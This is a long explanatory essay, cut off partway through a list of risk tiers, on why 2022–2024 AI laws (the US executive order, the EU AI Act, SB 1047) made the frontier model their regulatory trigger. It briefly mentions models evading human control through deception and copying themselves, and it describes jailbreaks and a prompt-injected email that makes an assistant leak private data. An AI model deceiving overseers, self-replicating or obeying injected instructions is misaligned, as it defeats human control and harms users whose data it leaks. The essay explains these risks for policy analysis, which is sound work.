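# Why the individual frontier model became the unit of AI regulation

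## Models, uses, companies and society as targets of law

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that deals with the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. It took shape between 2022 and 2024. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk" (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

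Earlier AI rules mostly applied to particular uses of software. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators before ChatGPT applied each sector's existing law to software that screened job applicants, scored borrowers or assessed tenants. The law applied because of the decision the software helped someone make. The newer rules apply to the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

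### Foundation models, frontier models and training compute

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, plus the code that arranges them. Training uses data to adjust these numbers repeatedly, improving the model's outputs. Heim and Koessler use "system" for everything beyond that, such as the interface or the connections to other software. They point out that there was no agreed boundary between a model and a system, which is awkward for a law that depends on one.

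Much AI software does one task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The training usually needs no human labelling. A language model, for example, might guess a missing word in a sentence and have its parameters adjusted according to the error. The resulting model is general but unfinished, and the Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because others build on it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, or just write instructions for it. The group also warned that when so many people build on the same few models, a defect in one passes to everything built on it. EU law calls the nearest category a general-purpose AI model.

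*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

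The word "could" in that definition lets the duties begin before anyone knows which model will first have such capabilities. In July 2023, the paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have them, but that nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first. It excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones like a program that searches for toxic molecules, on the ground that more targeted rules suit a tool whose harm is foreseeable. It also acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation. As an initial way to find candidates, it suggested looking for models trained with a very large amount of computation.

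Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold in a law is a particular value of this total. The total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand such processors would take a little over five weeks to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, and about a year to complete one of 10^26. Real runs take longer because processors seldom sustain their rated speed.

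### How one model reaches millions of people

Some people use a model directly, through its developer's own product. OpenAI (2026) reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Many others use a model inside another company's product, usually through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to a model running on another company's computers. OpenAI's API was processing over 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and OpenAI (2025) reported on its 2025 developer conference page that 4 million developers had built with its tools. These are the company's own figures and cover all its models together, so they show only the overall scale of the traffic.

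Businesses can gain access to a model in several ways. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, summarising a report by the UK's competition authority, lists partnership with the model's developer, paid access through an API, and ready-made plug-ins, with Expedia and Duolingo among its examples. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyse a closer relationship, in which a business pays the provider for computing power to fine-tune the model on the business's own data, so both contribute to the quality of the output. Some developers also publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

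A patient may therefore depend on a model whose developer has never heard of the clinic. Wang and colleagues describe the firms in between as adapters, who modify a model for some purpose, and integrators, who build it into an application. In their view, a more basic legal difficulty than the number of firms is that once a firm has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original from the modification to see which one caused the harm. A car maker, by contrast, can take out a faulty brake and examine it.

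### What a law can pick out

The unit of regulation is the thing a law picks out to determine when its duties apply. A law on AI could pick out a model, a use, a service, a company or an effect on society, and each has older precedents outside AI. Every such law has a trigger (what makes the law apply), an addressee (who must obey it) and a duty (what they must do).

| Unit | Example outside AI | Trigger | Addressee | Duty |
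|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, or product | A medicine | A new drug on its way to market | Its maker | Show that the drug is safe and works |
| Use | A speed limit | Driving on a certain road | The driver | Stay below the limit |
| Service | Taxis | Carrying passengers for money | The operator | Hold a permit and vet the drivers |
| Company | A bank | The firm's size or type of business | The bank | Hold enough capital and accept supervision |
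| Effect on society | An air-quality standard | Too much pollution in a city's air | A public authority | Draw up a plan to reduce it |

The drug and bank examples come from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which calls the corresponding approaches model-based and entity-based regulation and contrasts both with use-based regulation. The last row differs from the others because a city's air can be too dirty even when no single driver or factory has broken a rule, so the law has to make somebody responsible for the total.

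Actual regimes separate these targets less neatly than the table does, since a rule about a product can include a rule about its use. *AI Model Registries* (2024) observes that official registers of medical devices, pesticides and chemicals, which all list products, often require the developer to state what each product is for.

The choice of unit also changes what people do. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, although the public's worry was about the crop rather than the technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which fell outside the rule and cause random mutations that can yield similar commercial traits.

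An AI model can trigger a legal duty but cannot be its addressee, because a model cannot obey the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the US executive order defined a kind of model, then placed reporting duties on companies that were developing one or showed an intent to. A trigger can also combine facts about the model and the company. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* reports that California and New York use computing power together with revenue to distinguish large developers from small ones, so both help determine who is bound.

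A law's duties may apply to something other than the model that triggers them. A law could require the developer of a large model to test that model or protect its parameters from theft. It could also use the model only to determine which firms to regulate, then impose duties on the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this arrangement as a blend of model-based and entity-based regulation. Their examples of such duties include protecting secret algorithms and watching for saboteurs among the staff, which need not concern the model that brought the firm under the law.

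"The law regulates the model" can mean that a model triggers the law or that the law's duties are about a model, and a statute may do one without the other. Writers in the field also use "target" in different ways. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the "targets" of regulation are businesses and other organisations, but when Wang and colleagues call general-purpose AI a poor "regulatory target", they mean the technology. The model's role as a trigger matters most for the history of 2022 to 2024 because it separates the new laws from the older ones.

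### Accident, misuse and structure

People's views on what the law should target depend partly on how they imagine AI causing harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most discussion sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when a political saboteur makes a fake video or a fraudster automates deceptive emails. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

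They thought this division left out a good deal because both categories concern the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The resulting remedies are guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Their third perspective, structure, covers earlier causes, including how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives shape the technology.

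Zwetsloot and Dafoe use railways before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track a country's submarines and missiles, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it might then escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself, and the fighting that followed might not involve AI.

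An apparent accident can also have structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

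Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the danger. With misuse and accidents, it often would. In a structural case, the danger would stay about the same because somebody else faces the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues that structure is primarily a way of looking at risks rather than a separate category of them, and that one event can have structural causes and still be an accident or a misuse. One reader objected that "accident" was too kind a word for the Uber crash, because the engineers had decided to put appearances ahead of safety. The choice of label matters for law because it tends to suggest whom to regulate: the user for "misuse", the maker of the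 system for "accident", and nobody in particular for "structure".

### One model under five kinds of law

Suppose a developer trains a very capable model and sells access to it. A criminal uses it to break into a payroll company's computers. A small firm builds a tool on the same model to summarise patients' notes, a hospital buys the tool, and one of its summaries leaves out an allergy. Two rival developers see how well the model sells and cut their own safety testing from months to weeks.

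A law triggered by the model would bind its developer before any of this happened. It could require tests for hacking ability, and a good test might lead the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. The same tests would probably miss the allergy. Wang and colleagues argue that a model's behavior in practice depends on how others have tuned it, what instructions they give it and who is using it, so testing the bare model cannot adequately reveal harms that arise from the combination. The law need not address the race directly. It may still slow the race a little, because if rivals' models also cross the threshold, every developer must run the same tests and none can gain by lawfully skipping them.

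Laws on use can deal with the criminal, since breaking into computers is a crime whatever the tool. Medical rules could make the hospital check its summaries, but the hospital can't see inside the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about risks such as deception, which arise in training and are hard for users to detect. Laws on use don't address the race, because no user has done anything.

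If the law regulated services, the company offering access to the model might have to verify its customers and close suspicious accounts. That would hamper the criminal unless the developer had also published the model's parameters, in which case the criminal could run a copy at home. The seller of the hospital tool also provides a service, and could be required to check the tool's accuracy.

A law aimed at large companies, such as those that spend above a set amount on AI research, could govern how a developer tests, whom it hires and how it decides that a product is ready. This would address some of the pressures behind the race, one firm at a time. It would not cover the small firm that built the hospital tool, which would fall below the spending threshold.

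Only a law triggered by an effect on society would start from the race itself. Such a law might require an authority to act when testing times fell across the industry or computer break-ins rose across the economy, but it would offer very little to the payroll company and the patient.

The model is therefore a strong unit of regulation against the first harm, a weak one against the second and at best an indirect one against the third, so its prominence needs explaining.

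### The question and five answers to it

Why did some prominent AI laws and draft laws between 2022 and 2024 use the individual, very capable model as their trigger, when lawmakers could have chosen uses, services, companies or social effects instead?

1. The danger lies in the model: dangerous capabilities form during training and travel with every copy, so the law should act where they arise.
2. Officials chose what they could measure, and a model with a known amount of training compute is far easier to identify and count than a use or a social effect.
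3. Developers shaped the choice by cooperating with governments and helping to write the proposals that governments took up.
4. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened a short period of political attention, and rules about models were the proposal that lay ready.
5. Harms that many actors produce together had no obvious addressee, so lawmakers turned to something that had an owner.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but their predictions differ. If lawmakers chose the model because the danger lies in it, they should have kept to it even where it was hard to measure. If they chose it because it could be measured, they should become less attached to it as training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. If the developers' influence decided the choice, the duties in the texts should look much like what those companies had already offered to do.

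## What lawmakers wrote between 2022 and 2024

The clearest examples of law aimed at very capable models are a US executive order, a chapter of the EU's AI Act, two US senators' outline for a licensing law, and a California bill. Only the EU chapter is in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Congress never enacted the outline, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

### The US executive order

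President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a foundation model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are close to those Anderljung and colleagues listed three months earlier, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added to biological ones. The definition applies regardless of safeguards, so a model that refuses to discuss pathogens still counts if it has the underlying ability.

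A company would struggle to tell whether its model met that description. Section 4.2 of the order therefore required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This went further than Anderljung and colleagues, who had wanted to leave narrow scientific tools to other rules. For general-purpose models, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, compute was the only test, so a company did not have to report a model just below the threshold, whatever the model could do.

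Companies developing or planning such a model had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how those parameters were protected, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The federal standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on the model copying itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those interim tests, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with bioweapons had no results on that subject to report.

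Parts of section 4.2 applied to other firms. Anyone with a computing cluster capable in theory of more than 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and power. Running at full speed, a cluster at that limit would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report when foreign customers trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The provisional threshold for those models was again 10^26 operations.

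An executive order cannot give the president new powers over private companies, so the reporting duty needed a basis in an existing statute. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to ensure it can supply the national defence. Oddly, this shifted officials' reasons for the duty towards defence supply. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, in the Federal Register (2024), it began with the makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software. It argued that these firms would want to build powerful models into their products, so the government needed to know how many firms were developing such models, how reliable the models were, and whether it should stimulate their development. The proposal discussed danger to the public mostly in terms of accidents with defence equipment and attacks by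 foreign adversaries or armed groups.

This shows that a model threshold can serve industrial policy as well as safety, and that the order's text alone can't settle which of the five explanations is right. The department had to argue from the statute it was using, so its argument shouldn't be read as the whole motive for the order.

The department had already sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it believed were developing such models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting quarterly. A company would have to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer questions. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had sent seven consecutive reports with nothing new in them.

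The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that answering its questions would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The order applied mostly to models that did not exist yet, since the department noted that all or virtually all of the models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2 set no fine, so any penalty for refusing to report would have had to come from the Defense Production Act. Trump repealed the order four months after the department proposed the quarterly rule that depended on it. *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025), a client note by the law firm DLA Piper on Biden's last export controls, mentions the repeal.

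### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

While drafting the AI Act, the EU added a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter it. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which experts judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The second is through a decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission may decide this on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

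The EU threshold creates a presumption, not a fixed rule. Taylor Wessing's legal guide *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes how a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, can contest the classification. The Commission keeps a public list of the models in the category. The Institute for Law & AI notes that passing the EU threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be covered, whereas passing the American placeholder was both.

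The criteria for the Commission's own decisions include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and how many users the model has. The last criterion describes the market, so two identical models could end up in different categories if one had many more users. The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also extends beyond a model's own behaviour to effects on public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole" that can spread through the businesses building on the model. The EU was therefore at least partly concerned with effects on society, even though it made the model the trigger for its rules.

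The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the American one because it wanted to include some existing models from the start, whereas the American threshold was set above them to catch future models. The European Commission explains that the EU threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. It estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and says that only a handful of companies develop them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for instance if better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation.

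A provider must first notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. Article 55 then requires it to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. These duties come on top of lighter ones for all general-purpose models. The EU went further than section 4.2 by requiring providers to carry out tests as well as share results. It did not require licences, so a provider that has notified the Commission doesn't have to wait for a permit. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties.

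The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can now fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion could be fined up to 300 million.

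### A licence to build a model

In September 2023, a few weeks before Biden's order, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline for a national AI law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Their main proposal was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. It would apply to companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models (the outline's example was GPT-4) or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

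To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted people harmed by models or systems to be able to sue AI companies.

A reporting rule lets a company train and sell a model unless the government finds some other power to stop it, while a licensing rule makes the company wait until an official agrees. The scope of the rule therefore matters much more under licensing, but the framework left it vague. It gave no compute threshold and did not define "sophisticated". It also combined two kinds of law, covering GPT-4 because of what it was and facial recognition because of how people used it. The framework remained an outline, and Congress did not enact it.

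The United States came closer to licensing in a much narrower field, exports. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on the parameters of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the parameters. Companies would have needed a licence to send those parameters abroad, but not to train a model or sell access to it at home. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that some compliance requirements were to start on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and officials had instructions not to enforce it.

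### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the most detailed of the four. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices.

The bill also addressed the problem of modified models that Wang and colleagues later described. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars, became the developer of a new covered model. If the firm did less fine-tuning than that, the original developer's duty of care still extended to the modified copy.

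An earlier version of the bill, which the state senate passed in May 2024, was broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. As training methods improved, that clause would have brought in cheaper models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this performance test with the $100 million cost condition. That condition would have excluded more large training runs over time, because computing gets cheaper and more of them would eventually have cost less than $100 million. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but changing the dollar figure, apart from adjusting it for inflation, would have required a new law.

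The purpose of all this was to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least 500 million dollars of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious enough crime
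- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

A covered model also had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it. The harm did not count if a criminal used information from the model that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The earlier example of a hospital summary that omitted an allergy would have fallen far short of the definition.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Duties that start this early only work if a developer can tell in advance that its model will be covered, and it can estimate a training run's computation beforehand much more easily than the model's abilities.

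Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also need a yearly independent audit. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill protected employees who reported dangers. Firms that rented out computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

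SB 1047 would have had each developer judge its own model, so it wasn't a licensing bill, though people sometimes describe it as one. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance, but not individual models. If a developer judged its model wrongly, the attorney general could have sued.

For violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The developer of a model that only just passed the 100-million-dollar condition would therefore have faced a maximum penalty of about 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for a later one, apart from any damages. The EU instead bases its maximum on the company's turnover, so a very large company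 could face a much bigger fine there for a model that cost no more to train.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. He disagreed mainly about what should trigger regulation. He thought the key question was whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on an assessment of the system's actual risks.

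He gave two main reasons for preferring the assessment of risks, and they lead to different laws. The first was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and a law covering only large models would then give the public a false sense of security. If that's right, SB 1047 covered too few models, and a better law might still regulate models but choose them by capability. The second was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, which is an argument for regulating uses instead.

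Newsom's worry about small models was reasonable but speculative, and he named no small model that was already this dangerous. The legislature had also made the bill more vulnerable to this objection when, after May, it removed a clause that would have covered some cheaper models. That clause probably would not have covered the specialised models he had in mind, because it compared models by their general performance.

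His argument about uses is harder to reconcile with the bill's text. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but it placed its duties on the developer of the model, on firms that rented out large amounts of computing, and on auditors. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have taken on any duties by doing so. The developer would have had to test the model for critical harm whether or not any shop used it. The bill's premise was that a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even when most of its customers only want help with their emails.

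Companies had lobbied on the bill, and Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so it can't be treated as a full account of his reasons. But it shows that by September 2024 the choice of which unit to regulate was openly disputed in politics.

### What became binding

The proposals of these years relied on compute thresholds, licensing, evaluations and reporting. Compute thresholds became binding in both the United States and the EU. The American threshold lasted until January 2025, and the EU's is still in force as a presumption.

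The mandatory survey of January 2024 put the American reporting duty into practice, but only for the few companies the Commerce Department had identified. In the EU, providers have had to notify the Commission about their models and report serious incidents since August 2025.

Of the four texts, only the EU Act legally required developers to test for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have required the same in California.

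Neither the United States nor the EU ever required a license to build or release a frontier model. From 2023, China required security assessments for some public AI services, but its rules applied to the service, not the model. The closest American equivalent to licensing was the export control of 2025, which was abandoned before its main requirements took effect. The more a measure would have let officials stop a model in advance, the less of it survived. This is some evidence against a simple version of the first explanation, in which lawmakers saw the model itself as the danger. If they had been convinced of that, more of them would probably have demanded approval before release, as they do for new medicines.

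### How much of AI law was about models

Most AI law of these years dealt with subjects other than frontier models. Even in Executive Order 14110, the reporting duties for models and clusters fit on one of its 36 pages in the Federal Register. The order's eight guiding principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

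One of the EU Act's 13 chapters covers general-purpose models. Others prohibit certain practices, regulate high-risk systems in detail, and require companies to disclose some uses of AI. American states and the UK also did much of their work through rules on particular decisions or through existing regulators. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, covers AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In California, Governor Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047.

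There was very little model-based law in 2022. The three American texts all appeared between September 2023 and September 2024, and the EU adopted its final text in 2024.

Lawmakers added a small number of model-based rules, aimed at a few companies and a few very severe harms, to a much larger body of law that still regulated uses. The question is why, for those harms in particular, several sets of lawmakers chose the same unusual trigger within about a year.

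| Text | Trigger | Addressee | Main duties | Sanction | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies developing such a model or intending to; owners of large computing clusters | Report training plans, test results and security of parameters | None in section 4.2 itself; depended on the Defense Production Act | Mandatory survey in January 2024; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
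| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (2024) | High impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The model's provider | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
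| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | A sophisticated general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk situations | Companies developing such models | Obtain a licence, test before release, manage risks, report incidents | Enforcement by an oversight body, and private lawsuits | An outline that Congress did not enact |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars of computing, or large-scale fine-tuning of a covered model | The model's developer; operators of computing clusters | Write a safety protocol, test for critical harm, undergo audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

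## The case that the danger lies in the model

The most direct explanation is that lawmakers believed the danger arose in the model. Anderljung and colleagues set out the reasoning in July 2023, three months before Biden's order, by describing three problems. Developers can't foresee everything a new model will be able to do, they can't reliably keep people from misusing it after release, and its abilities may soon reach people whom no regulator can control. Any one of these problems would be a fairly weak reason to single out models. For example, many products turn out to have unforeseen uses, and their makers can usually withdraw the products. The argument is strongest where all three problems affect the same model.

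### Abilities nobody planned

As developers add computing power, data and parameters, a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly enough to forecast. Particular skills are harder to predict. Anderljung and colleagues cite models that suddenly became much better at unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and doing modular arithmetic once they passed a certain size. A developer might therefore predict a new model's error rate quite well and still not know whether it could plan a cyberattack. Testing helps, but nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do.

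The uncertainty continues after release. Users discovered that they could improve a model's answers by telling it to reason step by step. Customers can fine-tune a model, and giving it access to a calculator or a search engine lets it do more. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. All this is further reason to worry, but it also makes testing before release a weaker remedy, because tests can only show what a model does with the techniques the testers know.

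Researchers already disagreed in 2023 about whether abilities really appear suddenly. Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests, a criticism that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats as an open question. For example, suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^10, which is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. A test that credits only fully correct answers would show almost no ability and then a steep rise, even though the model had been getting better at single digits all along.

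Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether a sum is right. They also argued that a smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if researchers know beforehand which one to choose. For example, a wrong answer to a sum could count as "less wrong" if the number is close, or if the model made only one mistake in the working, and these two measures could give different forecasts.

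Later work has not settled the matter. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies still found sharp jumps when they used continuous measures. It also describes an analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly changed in how well it used earlier text in a prompt, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This is a basic skill and not a dangerous one. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a less dramatic explanation, that larger models predictably get better at learning from examples in a prompt and that further training helps them follow instructions. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) found results consistent with abrupt transitions, but in too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

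The legal argument doesn't depend on abilities making true jumps. If a model's ability to break into computers improves smoothly on a measure that nobody was tracking, its developer will still be surprised. A reliable way to forecast dangerous abilities would weaken the argument, because a law could then cover only the models likely to have them. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers would find one. If abilities do arrive abruptly during training, a test of the finished model comes late. Anderljung and colleagues suggested also testing checkpoints, which are copies that developers save partway through.

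### Safeguards that fail and copies that spread

A developer that knows about a dangerous ability can train the model to refuse harmful requests. But in 2023, users were already getting round such refusals with carefully worded prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. Attackers could also hide instructions in ordinary text, such as a harmless-looking email that could lead an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop these models, also says the available defences are at an early stage.

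An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will give that knowledge to a terrorist. The article recommends assuming that all frontier models will eventually have enough knowledge to help terrorists if nothing restrains them, because a model that can reason like a chemist will understand explosives. On that assumption, safety depends increasingly on the restraints. Yet there appeared to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack.

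Restraints also matter less once other people have the model. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples of how quickly capabilities had spread.

| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | Use by anyone who wanted it | Immediate | Nvidia published the model |
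| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Copies on public websites | About a week | People posted the parameters, against Meta's terms |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 |
| GPT-3 | Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind built its own, better model |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers built a similar model and published it |

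They warned that these cases weren't necessarily typical, and the times measure different things. Gopher shows how soon one large laboratory could overtake another, but DeepMind was a company that a law could regulate, and it didn't announce Gopher until a year after building it. Alpaca was cheap, but later research suggested that this kind of imitation falls short of the larger model's abilities. LLaMA is the most worrying example. Meta gave the parameters only to researchers who applied for them, but it lost control of them within about a week and had no way to recall the copies.

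### Why the duties would begin before release

Suppose a developer releases a model without knowing that it can find and exploit flaws in power station software. Users discover the ability, some of them get around the model's refusals, and someone copies the parameters. Officials could still fine the developer, but the fine wouldn't stop people with copies from using the ability. If this is plausible, the best time for the law to act is before release.

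This is also why Anderljung and colleagues thought that rules for particular sectors would miss part of the risk. They considered existing and proposed rules for settings such as policing and critical infrastructure valuable, but such rules depend on supervising companies that a regulator can identify. A health regulator can inspect hospitals, but it cannot supervise a criminal gang or a hostile government. When a model has an unexpected ability, nobody knows in advance which users to watch, but the developer is much easier to find.

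The resulting proposal had the developer assess what dangerous things a model could do and how well people could control it, with outside experts checking the work. A fixed procedure would then link the result to a decision about release, and they gave an example for each level of risk:

- **No severe risk:** a chatbot that can answer school-level biology questions could go out without extra restrictions.
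- **No severe risk found, but real uncertainty:** an assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new ideas of its own, would need careful monitoring, perhaps for a year.
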